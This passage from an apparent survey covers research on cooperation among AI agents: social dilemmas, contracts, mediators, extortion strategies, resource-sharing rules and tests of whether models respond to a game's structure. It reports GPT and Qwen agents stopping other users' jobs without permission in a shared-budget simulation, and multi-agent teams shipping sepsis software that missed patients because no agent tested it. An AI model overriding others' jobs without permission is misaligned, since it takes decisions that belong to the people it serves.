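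An agent that depends on another party can end up worse off whatever it does itself. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's four dilemmas, contracts helped language models more than repeated play or a mediator did. If the other party won't sign a contract, the agent can look for a better outside option and leave if it finds one.

### Whose benefit the agent serves

The premise that an agent aims at joint benefit is the easiest to doubt. A booking assistant works for one team, and that team may not want it to give up good slots for the other team. Paliskara and colleagues also found that serving people through separate agents can leave the group worse off. In their largest comparison, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs on a shared budget too small for all of them. The table shows what share of the best possible value each arrangement achieved.

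| Model | One agent for everybody | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Selfishness explains only part of this. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, and no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. In a similar task, where agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value. Once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the teams reached roughly 97% without needing to become more generous. One agent serving everybody achieved 92%.

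The budget simulation also shows a danger in aiming only for joint benefit. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent that cared only about joint benefit would have good reason to interfere. Joint benefit is therefore a poor goal unless the agent also respects what each person is entitled to decide.

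An agent can sometimes cooperate without valuing other people's payoffs. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes cooperation that serves the agent's own ends from cooperation that comes from valuing the other party's outcomes. The first kind is enough in stag hunts, in trades across issues and in dilemmas that are likely to continue. But an agent that doesn't value the other party's outcomes has no reason to cooperate in a single-round dilemma or when it is the stronger party.

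The last round of a repeated game can help show whether an agent values its partner's payoff or cooperates only to keep the partner cooperating, because no later rounds remain. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, Claude 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise did so more often when the partner's face had shown cooperative emotions. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have cooperated earlier only to keep its partner cooperating. Claude 4.6 may value the partner's payoff, but it may also just have repeated what had worked for 19 rounds.

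### Whether people respond in kind

In experimental games, people have often cooperated less with machines than with other people, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. If it persists, people will mostly exploit an agent that cooperates in the hope that they will do the same.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested this with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Before choosing, the two players sent each other two messages each. Mutual cooperation paid 70 points and mutual defection 40, while a lone defector got 80 and its victim 10. The partner was either another student or GPT-4 with one of three instructions:

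- **Selfish:** care only about its own payoff.
- **Cooperative:** maximise the partner's payoff as well as its own.
- **Fair:** care about fairness and the partner's payoff, but put its own interests somewhat first.

Half of the groups knew whether they were playing with people or machines. In these groups, students cooperated about as often with fair agents as with other students. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about a full standard deviation less with selfish ones. The pattern was much the same in the groups that didn't know.

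Cooperative agents always kept their promises, but students who met them were divided over whether others would cooperate in return or take advantage. Fair agents sometimes broke an agreement, mainly to avoid exploitation or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to a partner who is willing to cooperate but ready to stop. They also found that students cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises. That result combines all three kinds of agent, which also wrote different messages, so it doesn't show that breaking promises *caused* students to cooperate. An agent that broke promises because of this finding would risk its reputation on very weak evidence.

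The experiment took place in spring 2024, and newer results suggest that an agent can overcome the penalty without breaking promises. In Anwar and Georgalos' study, GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and people who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with it than with another person. The gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the last three games. GPT-5.2 could punish a partner in later rounds, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents met each student only once, so the newer study doesn't show what would happen in a single encounter.

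People didn't strictly reciprocate with GPT-5.2, either. With human partners, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40%. With GPT-5.2, tit-for-tat disappeared and an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with human partners. There were so few defections that the estimates can't reliably separate people who would never retaliate from people who would have but never had reason to. People also carried out only about half of their threats to punish, but almost always kept their promises to cooperate.

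An agent may not need goodwill from its partner if the partner adapts sensibly. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) prove a result of this kind, assuming that members of a population do nearly as well against any partner as their best fixed action would have done, and that they reach efficient outcomes with one another. An agent that has watched them can imitate a member for long enough to learn its partner's preferences, then commit to a strategy whose best response also gives the partner a good payoff.

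Neither assumption is enough on its own. Partners who only adapt may settle into a bad outcome and have no reason to reveal what they want. If they only cooperate well among themselves, they may punish an outsider forever after one wrong move. The imitation also has to be brief, because the bound on the data needed contains the factor $N^{2(m+1)}$ for *N* actions and *m* rounds of imitation. With two actions, the factor is 256 for three rounds and about 4.2 million for ten.

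### Extortion and mutual pressure

A partner that adapts to whatever the agent does is easy to help but also easy to exploit. Extortion is a strategy for repeated games that rewards the partner for cooperating but keeps most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson gave it an exact form in 2012. If *P* is the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner makes sure that the two players' average payoffs satisfy

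$$s_{\text{extortioner}} - P = \chi\,(s_{\text{partner}} - P), \qquad \chi > 1$$

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and χ = 3, the extortioner could cooperate 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after the partner exploits it, 27% after it exploits the partner, and never after mutual defection. If the partner always defects, it soon gets only 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner averages 3.73. A partner that only looks for its best response will therefore always cooperate, although each player could have had 3 points per round if both had always cooperated.

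A partner that refuses gives up 0.91 points per round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. This gives an extortioner that can learn an incentive to change, but it won't change the behavior of one that can't. The exploitative partners in de Melo and colleagues' experiment followed a fixed extortion strategy, so the models that mostly defected against them probably gave up points.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that vulnerability to extortion can lead learning agents to cooperate. The agents were small sequence models, which choose each action based on the whole game so far. This lets them adjust to a co-player during a game, even though their weights stay fixed until training resumes.

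The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the other player got −1. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple players whose probability of cooperating was set at random for the first round and for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they had, so they had to work it out from its moves.

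Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards than expected, and with predictive policy improvement, in which the model also predicts future moves and rewards. This second method simulates 15 rounds ahead, favours the actions that do better in the simulations, and then trains the model on the resulting games. With both methods, agents learned to cooperate with each other.

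They learned to defect if Weis and colleagues told them who their co-player was, or if they trained only against another learning agent. The researchers explain this by separating the process into three steps:

1. **Adapting.** An agent trained only against the random players learned to identify each one and find the best response within a game.
2. **Extorting.** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. It earned about 0.9 per round with predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 with A2C.
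3. **Pushing back.** When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then in what they learned from them.

In the full mixture, the random players keep the agents adaptable, which lets each agent put pressure on the other. An agent that already knows its co-player doesn't need to adapt in this way, so its co-player can't pressure it through its adaptability. The last step was less reliable with A2C, as some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell into mutual defection.

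This is good evidence for the mechanism in one small game, but this route to cooperation depends on both sides being adaptable. An adaptable agent that meets a fixed extortioner is in the same position as the frozen agent. Weis and colleagues suggest that larger models could learn to cooperate in the same way because they already adapt to what they read, but their experiments don't test this.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning consistently made language models greedy, across several model families. Advantage Alignment, a training method that accounts for how other agents learn, instead taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. These agents held up even against opponents trained to exploit them.

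### Training agents to limit power

Agents can also learn to avoid situations in which others could do them serious harm. Li and Dennis penalize one-step adversarial power, using a weight λ that sets how much reward the agent will give up for safety. In their small game, the penalty reduces the value of the risky action to 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers a guaranteed reward of 2 once λ is above one third.

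The penalty has to apply in every situation, including ones that should never arise. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop protecting themselves as soon as somebody deviated from the plan, and would return to a fragile assembly line immediately after a member had failed.

Li and Dennis tried two ways of training an agent. The first occasionally replaces a partner's action with the most harmful one available, so that the agent learns from the damage. The second calculates the possible damage at every step and subtracts it directly. They tested both in a simulated kitchen, where one cook has onions, the other has tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a private pot, and they share a closer one. The pair can make eight soups if both use their private pots, or nine if one uses the shared pot, but the other can then ruin a soup with a single wrong ingredient.

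| Training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Occasional harmful actions | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Direct penalty | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

The direct penalty cut each cook's exposure by about 60% and reduced the reward by 10%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely a partner is to fail and how bad the failure would be. In a second version, the wrong ingredient caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. The direct penalty again lowered the reward by about 10 points, so it would make up for that loss if it prevented one explosion in roughly 10,000 games. Training with occasional harmful actions failed in this version because, at the low rate Li and Dennis used, the agents saw too few of them to learn reliably.

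All of these tests used agents with the same reward, so they don't show what happens when interests conflict. The penalty also protects only the agent itself. In Borah's shared pool, a king with this penalty might take more, because its subordinates could take any money it left. To make a powerful agent restrain itself, designers would need to penalise the harm it could do to others.

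## Helping other parties cooperate

An agent can also promote cooperation by changing the payoffs for everyone in the interaction. If the booking assistant only offers to alternate Tuesday mornings, the other team can take its turn and then refuse to give up the next one. But if the department lets the assistant cancel the bookings of any team that does this, alternating can become the better choice even for a team that cares only about itself.

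| Method | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation by advice | Information about what each party wants | The parties understand each other and still want the same thing |
| Mediation by delegation | Conflict, because nobody can exploit a party that has delegated | One party refuses to delegate |
| Binding agreement | Conflict and dependence | Nobody can observe or punish a breach |
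| Reputation | Information about past conduct | Observers can't tell why somebody defected |
| Incentives, including shares of a common resource | Conflict between private and group gains | Whoever sets them can't see who contributed |
| Choosing who meets whom | Power and dependence, through outside options | There is nobody else to meet |

All of these can also harm outsiders. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) notes that coordinated agents might raise profits for the people they serve while making consumers worse off.

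### Contracts, delegation and reputation

A contract can make cooperation the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players agree that a lone defector will pay the other player 3. The defector then keeps 2 and its partner gets 3, so cooperating is the best response to either move. Each player's dependence on the other falls from 85% to 18%, because its payoff now depends mainly on its own action. The correlation between their payoffs rises from −0.69 to +0.64.

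Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates. If each player either delegates or defects, both always get the same payoff, so their interests no longer conflict. But their dependence is still 67%, and if either defects, both get 1.

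*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods, along with repeated play and reputation, on six language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's averages given earlier come from this experiment. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other dilemmas, and were told to maximise their own points. For mediators and contracts, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design.

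The table adds two kinds of reputation to those averages, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
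| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, sufficiently long repeated play and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among selfish players. The differences in score therefore depend on how well the models used each mechanism. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate and scored only 0.243 with a mediator. Such models have almost disappeared from the populations that score near-perfectly after selection, so the middle column is the better guide for a designer who cannot choose which agents take part.

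Reputation was the weakest mechanism. Models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, even though that partner might have been punishing another player's defection. In theory, knowing about earlier partners should help models tell punishment from exploitation. In the experiment, it seemed to make results slightly worse, though the margins of error overlap. Models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

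Contracts did best on average, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. Most models also struggled to write contracts for the trust game, in which the two players have different roles. Their proposals made cooperation stable only 50–67% of the time, so an agent should be especially careful when drafting terms for unequal parties.

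### Stepping into a negotiation

A mediator that only gives advice has to decide when to speak. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests this with scenarios built from six negotiation exercises used at Harvard Law School. In one, a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played the negotiators, each with its own ranking of the options on every topic.

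The mediator considers after every turn whether to intervene. If it does, it takes the next turn itself. Liu and colleagues compared a generic mediator, which had two simple prompts for when and how to speak, with a "socially intelligent" one that works in four steps:

1. Look for differences in how the parties see the issues, harmful emotions, errors in reasoning and failures of communication.
2. Rate how urgent these problems are, and speak only if the score passes a threshold.
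3. Draft three strategies, drawing on established styles of mediation.
4. Choose the strategy that seems most likely to fix the problems, and write a message based on it.

GPT-4.1 measured consensus by inferring each negotiator's position on each topic from what it said, then scoring every pair from 0 to 1 on factors such as shared goals, acceptance of terms and cooperative tone. The main result is the change in consensus, calculated as the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Human judges agreed with the measure 91% of the time about which of two excerpts showed more consensus. The table gives the change in percentage points, and each figure is based on 30 conversations.

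| Negotiators' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator helped competing negotiators most. It made things worse for those who avoided difficult topics, possibly because it brought up disagreements they had been putting off. Liu and colleagues suggest that such friction can lead to a sounder agreement later, but they didn't follow the negotiations long enough to find out.

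Liu and colleagues also measured how soon the mediator spoke after consensus fell. With competing negotiators, the socially intelligent mediator responded about four times as fast as the generic one, though the paper defines this delay in turns and reports it in seconds. A faster response doesn't seem to be better in itself. When they tried three models as the mediator in a single exercise, the fastest, Claude Sonnet 4, raised consensus by 4.7 points, and the slowest, o4-mini, raised it by 9.3.

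A bigger problem is that parties can reach consensus on a poor deal. The two teams that wanted microscope mornings and the technician's help could fully agree on an even split and miss a trade that was better for both. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) also measured the value of the deals. In the experiment, 164 people each played a seller in a heated dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball shirt. Each dispute had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

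The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators. Where the two sides' priorities differed more, disputants with the AI earned more in total than those with a human, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, but in most real disputes a mediator would have to infer them from people who may have reasons to hide them.

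### Sharing out a common resource

Whoever controls a common resource can encourage cooperation by how they share it out. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with groups of four people and a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager gave out part of the pool, and each player decided how much to return and how much to keep. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200. Each player did best by keeping everything, unless this affected what they received later.

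The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then used these virtual players to train an AI manager to maximise the total that players kept. They tested the manager on 40 new groups and compared it with simple rules, each also tested on 40 groups.

| Sharing rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
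| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Learned by the AI | 65% | About 36% |

Equal shares let people keep everything at the others' expense. Proportional shares stop this, but anyone who once returns nothing never receives anything again, so most groups shrank to a few players or just one. The AI usually cut off such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Under the AI, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and the amounts were more equal. The AI was not clearly better than the mixed rule at keeping all four players active, since the difference was about two groups out of 40.

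Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule based on what the AI had learned. If the pool contains *R* units and player *i* last returned $c_i$, that player receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets 50. When it holds 180 units, *w* is only about 0.1, so a player who returned nothing gets about 4. The group therefore rebuilds the pool with its most cooperative members before bringing the others back.

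This rule did about as well as the original AI manager and produced more equal results. A retrained AI later earned players somewhat more, but players still preferred the simple rule and rated it fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly because the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described only the AI's goal. Even so, an agent that finds a good policy by trial and error should try to turn it into a rule that people can check.

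### Choosing who meets whom

Changing people's partners can give them better outside options, so they can leave a partner who exploits them. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added simple bots to networks of people playing a public goods game. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% during the game.

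An AI agent can help other parties cooperate by recommending who interacts with whom. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) trained an AI planner to recommend making or breaking links between players. The planner learned to place defectors in small, cooperative neighbourhoods, a more conciliatory approach than separating them from cooperators, which leaves them with no one to learn from. Groups with the planner ended the game with 77.7% cooperation, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links never changed.

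Bots can also affect cooperation just by taking up places in a network. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models people who either cooperate or defect with all their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Bots occupy randomly chosen places in the network. Neutral bots neither give nor take anything, while tit-for-tat bots reward cooperators and give defectors nothing.

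In the researchers' main example, each place has four neighbours, and cooperating takes 2 from the cooperator's payoff and adds 7 to a neighbour's. Without bots, their approximate formula puts long-run cooperation at about 42%, below the 50% expected if payoffs had no effect. The formula gives these results for the two kinds of bot.

| Bots | Share needed to pass 50% cooperation | Best share | Cooperation at the best share |
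|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 48% | 56% |
| Tit-for-tat | 5% | 41% | 78% |

A moderate number of bots shields cooperators from defectors. If there are too many bots, cooperators have too few human neighbours to form clusters or spread their behaviour. Neutral bots do nothing, so they help only by reducing contact between people, as empty places would.

More cooperation doesn't necessarily leave people better off. At the share that increases cooperation most, neutral bots raise it from 42% to 56%, but they also replace almost half of each person's neighbours with ones that give nothing, so the average payoff falls from 8.4 to about 5.8. With tit-for-tat bots, the average payoff rises to almost 16, provided that somebody supplies the rewards. Fu and colleagues also assume that payoffs have only a weak effect on whom people copy, and they did not test the model on real people. The idea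 of an intermediate optimum is worth testing, but these results don't justify filling 41% of a real network with bots.

### Giving somebody responsibility

Groups can fail even when every member has the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the software to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The models worked either alone or as a team of a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at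 most 5 for two less capable models.

Any of the nine agents could have tested the finished program, so each could leave it to the others. This resembles redundant dependence, where no single helper seems necessary. Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team across five models, and how much of that improvement these three behaviours accounted for.

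| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In a second task, recommending news articles, the lead and document together again worked best, but the three behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. The evidence that a safety lead helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why it helps.

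Appointing a leader helps less reliably when agents serve different people. In the shared-budget simulation described earlier, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. With four or eight users, the team did even better than one agent serving everybody. In group orders and bookings, however, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. The agent placing the order had usually been sent the important request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the message reached it. When the researchers reran Claude Opus 5's failed attempts, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of them, compared with 46% for just trying again.

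The clinic needed a different remedy because teams of Opus 5 agents often had all the facts about an urgent patient but offered a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Clearer instructions about booking and acting on information raised their success rate from 71% to 95%. A single agent without these instructions succeeded 84% of the time. Before appointing a leader, an agent that wants to help a group should therefore find out whether the group lacks priorities, information or permission to act.

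Sometimes agents only need a reason to act differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had eight jobs to complete with shared resources. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving every agent the same number lowered this to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.3. The numbers didn't change the payoffs, but they helped identical agents make different choices. They had no effect on Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

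### Neutrality when power is unequal

A mediator that treats unequal parties identically will usually leave the stronger one with the better deal. Suppose the microscope's owners and borrowers can share 100 if they agree, while without a deal the owners would get 40 and the borrowers 10. Nash's bargaining solution gives the owners 65 and the borrowers 35. A mediator that only clears up misunderstandings would probably lead them to a similar split.

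A mediator that aims for consensus could make things worse by pressuring whoever is least able to refuse, because that is the easiest way to reach agreement. If the borrowers gave in and accepted the 3 a.m. slot, ProMediate's consensus score could rise as much as it would for a fair rota.

Human mediators have argued about neutrality for decades. In 1981, Lawrence Susskind argued that environmental mediators should make sure the agreements they help reach are fair. Stulberg (2012) replied that without neutrality, nothing separates a mediator from "a bully or a philosopher king". Susskind later said that staying neutral takes "absolute diligence", according to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just How Important Is Neutrality in Mediation*.

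Part of the disagreement is about what neutrality means. CIArb, a professional body for arbitrators and mediators, gives a definition that includes both an absence of bias and an appropriate balancing of power. These can conflict when the parties are unequal. Gaffney, in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*, warns that mediators risk their neutrality by supporting the weaker party, and considers calling them "multi-partial" instead. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (2025) recommends that mediators disclose their biases so the parties can allow for them.

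A mediator can favour the weaker party only within limits. It could press the owners to accept an even split, since 50 is still better than their outside option of 40. But if that option were worth 60, they would refuse and leave the borrowers with 10. It is safer to improve the borrowers' alternatives. If the mediator tells them about a commercial laboratory that raises their outside option from 10 to 30, Nash's solution moves to 55 for the owners and 45 for the borrowers, without the mediator arguing for any particular split.

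Bias can also make a mediator more believable. In the contract dispute described earlier, firm A didn't know whether firm B's evidence was strong. If a mediator known to favour A says the evidence is strong, A has good reason to believe it. *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) analyses mediation as a game and finds that the best design depends on how severe the conflict is and how much the parties gain by misrepresenting what they know. No single rule about bias is therefore likely to suit every dispute.

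The most defensible position for an AI mediator is to favour no party's interests but to support each party's understanding of its choices and its freedom to refuse. It should explain the alternatives to a party that doesn't know them, and shouldn't help conclude a deal that rests on threats or false information. It should choose the split itself only if the parties, or an institution with authority over them, ask it to. It should also disclose who operates it and what it is trying to maximise. For example, if the microscope's owners supply the mediator, the borrowers need to know that before they tell it how badly they need Tuesday morning.

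## Testing the inference and its effect on cooperation

A test of this ability has to measure separately whether the agent infers the structure of the interaction correctly, whether that inference changes its behaviour, and whether the parties end up better off. A booking assistant may correctly infer that both teams need Tuesday morning and still claim the slot, because it claims every slot it wants. Another may offer to alternate because it tends to agree in general, and leave both teams better off by luck.

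*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) scored inference, choices and payoffs separately. The agent, the small model Qwen3-8B, played 50 rounds with scripted partners that cooperated with a fixed probability. In one version, it first rated the partner's warmth and competence. The first two rows for each game use F1, an accuracy score where 1 is perfect.

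| Game and measure | Without ratings | With ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: is the partner cooperative? | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: best choice | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: deviation from best payoff | 135% | 78% |
| Stag hunt: is the partner cooperative? | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Stag hunt: best choice | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Stag hunt: deviation from best payoff | 65% | 15% |

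Inference improved by about the same amount in both games, but choices improved five times as much in the stag hunt, where the best move depends on what the partner does. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best reply to such partners, so a higher payoff there can come from exploiting them more successfully.

Asking a model what it has inferred may also underestimate how much it has inferred. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, from three models' internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks. Acting optimally on the classifiers' readings would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, which means that much of the lost payoff arose after the inference. But a classifier can extract information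 that the model never uses, so an accurate reading doesn't prove that the model drew the conclusion itself.

### Same game, different words

An invariance test checks whether an agent responds to a game's structure or to its presentation. The tester first changes the wording, labels or units but keeps the structure, and the agent's behaviour should stay the same. The tester then keeps the wording and changes the structure, and the agent's behaviour should change to suit the new structure. Both parts are necessary because an agent that always defects would pass the first part without responding to the structure.

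Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define two presentations as equivalent if relabelling the actions turns one payoff table into the other. Their robustness score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{\log 2}\,\max_{f,f'} D_{JS}(\pi_f, \pi_{f'})$$

where $\pi_f$ is how often the model chooses each action under presentation *f*, and $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies and log 2 for frequencies with no overlap. They applied it to older data by Lorè and Heydari, reading the cooperation rates from published charts. The same games appeared as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends.

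| Model | Dilemma, business | Dilemma, friends | Harmony game, business | Harmony game, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, these rates give GPT-3.5 a score of 0.94 and GPT-4 a score of 0.05. But GPT-3.5 also mostly defected in the harmony game, where cooperating is always best, so its high score came from defecting regardless of the game's structure. GPT-4's choices depended on the structure in the business story but not in the story about friends. Both models are long obsolete, but a tester who used only one story would misjudge a new model in the same way.

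### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves every best response and equilibrium unchanged, so it should not change behaviour. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with five models, five languages and ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000. Each model played against itself, with each player described in its prompt as either cooperative or selfish. The last two columns give the cooperation rate of "cooperative" players minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points. Small stakes are those where no number exceeds 1.

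| Model | Cooperation, lowest to highest scale average | Persona effect, small stakes | Persona effect, larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

All five models failed, and Grok failed badly. The average over the models moved by only 15 points, because their curves often went in opposite directions. Within each model, the size of the effect also differed by a factor of about two between languages. This difference may not come from language itself, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

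Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated less when the stakes were small. A concern for fairness that doesn't grow with the payoffs could justify responding to their scale, but it doesn't explain this result, because it would matter more at small stakes and so lead to more cooperation.

The persona results suggest a simpler problem, which is that the models may have mistaken penalties for rewards. The numbers were penalties: 6 each if both players defected, 2 each if both cooperated, and 10 for a lone cooperator against 0 for the defector. A selfish player that read them as rewards would always "cooperate", to get 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. A player trying to raise the combined score would always "defect". This would reverse the personas' behavior, as happened with Qwen3 and Grok. Han and colleagues don't establish the cause, but a tester could rule out this misreading by first asking each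 model which of two results it would prefer.

### Changing the structure

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran both halves of the invariance test on twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

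Bin Tareaf changed the responder's outside option in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Normally both players get nothing if the responder rejects. In the changed version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40. Every model faced the same offers, from 10 to 50 points.

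Only one model, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, set its threshold correctly. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. People have roughly the same threshold in the ordinary game, so the model may have been reproducing a familiar result instead of comparing the offer with its outside option. Larger current models may well do better, but the test takes few resources and directly measures whether an agent uses an outside option.

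### Seeing only the total

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro play a game in which firms choose how much to produce. If firm *i* produces $x_i$ and all firms together produce *X*, its payoff is

$$\pi_i = x_i\,(b_i - X)$$

where $b_i$ is what a unit would be worth to the firm if total output were close to zero. With two firms and $b_i$ = 15, best responses lead to 5 units and a payoff of 25 each. If both cut back to 3.75 units, each gets about 28. In one run, the agents made this cut within five rounds.

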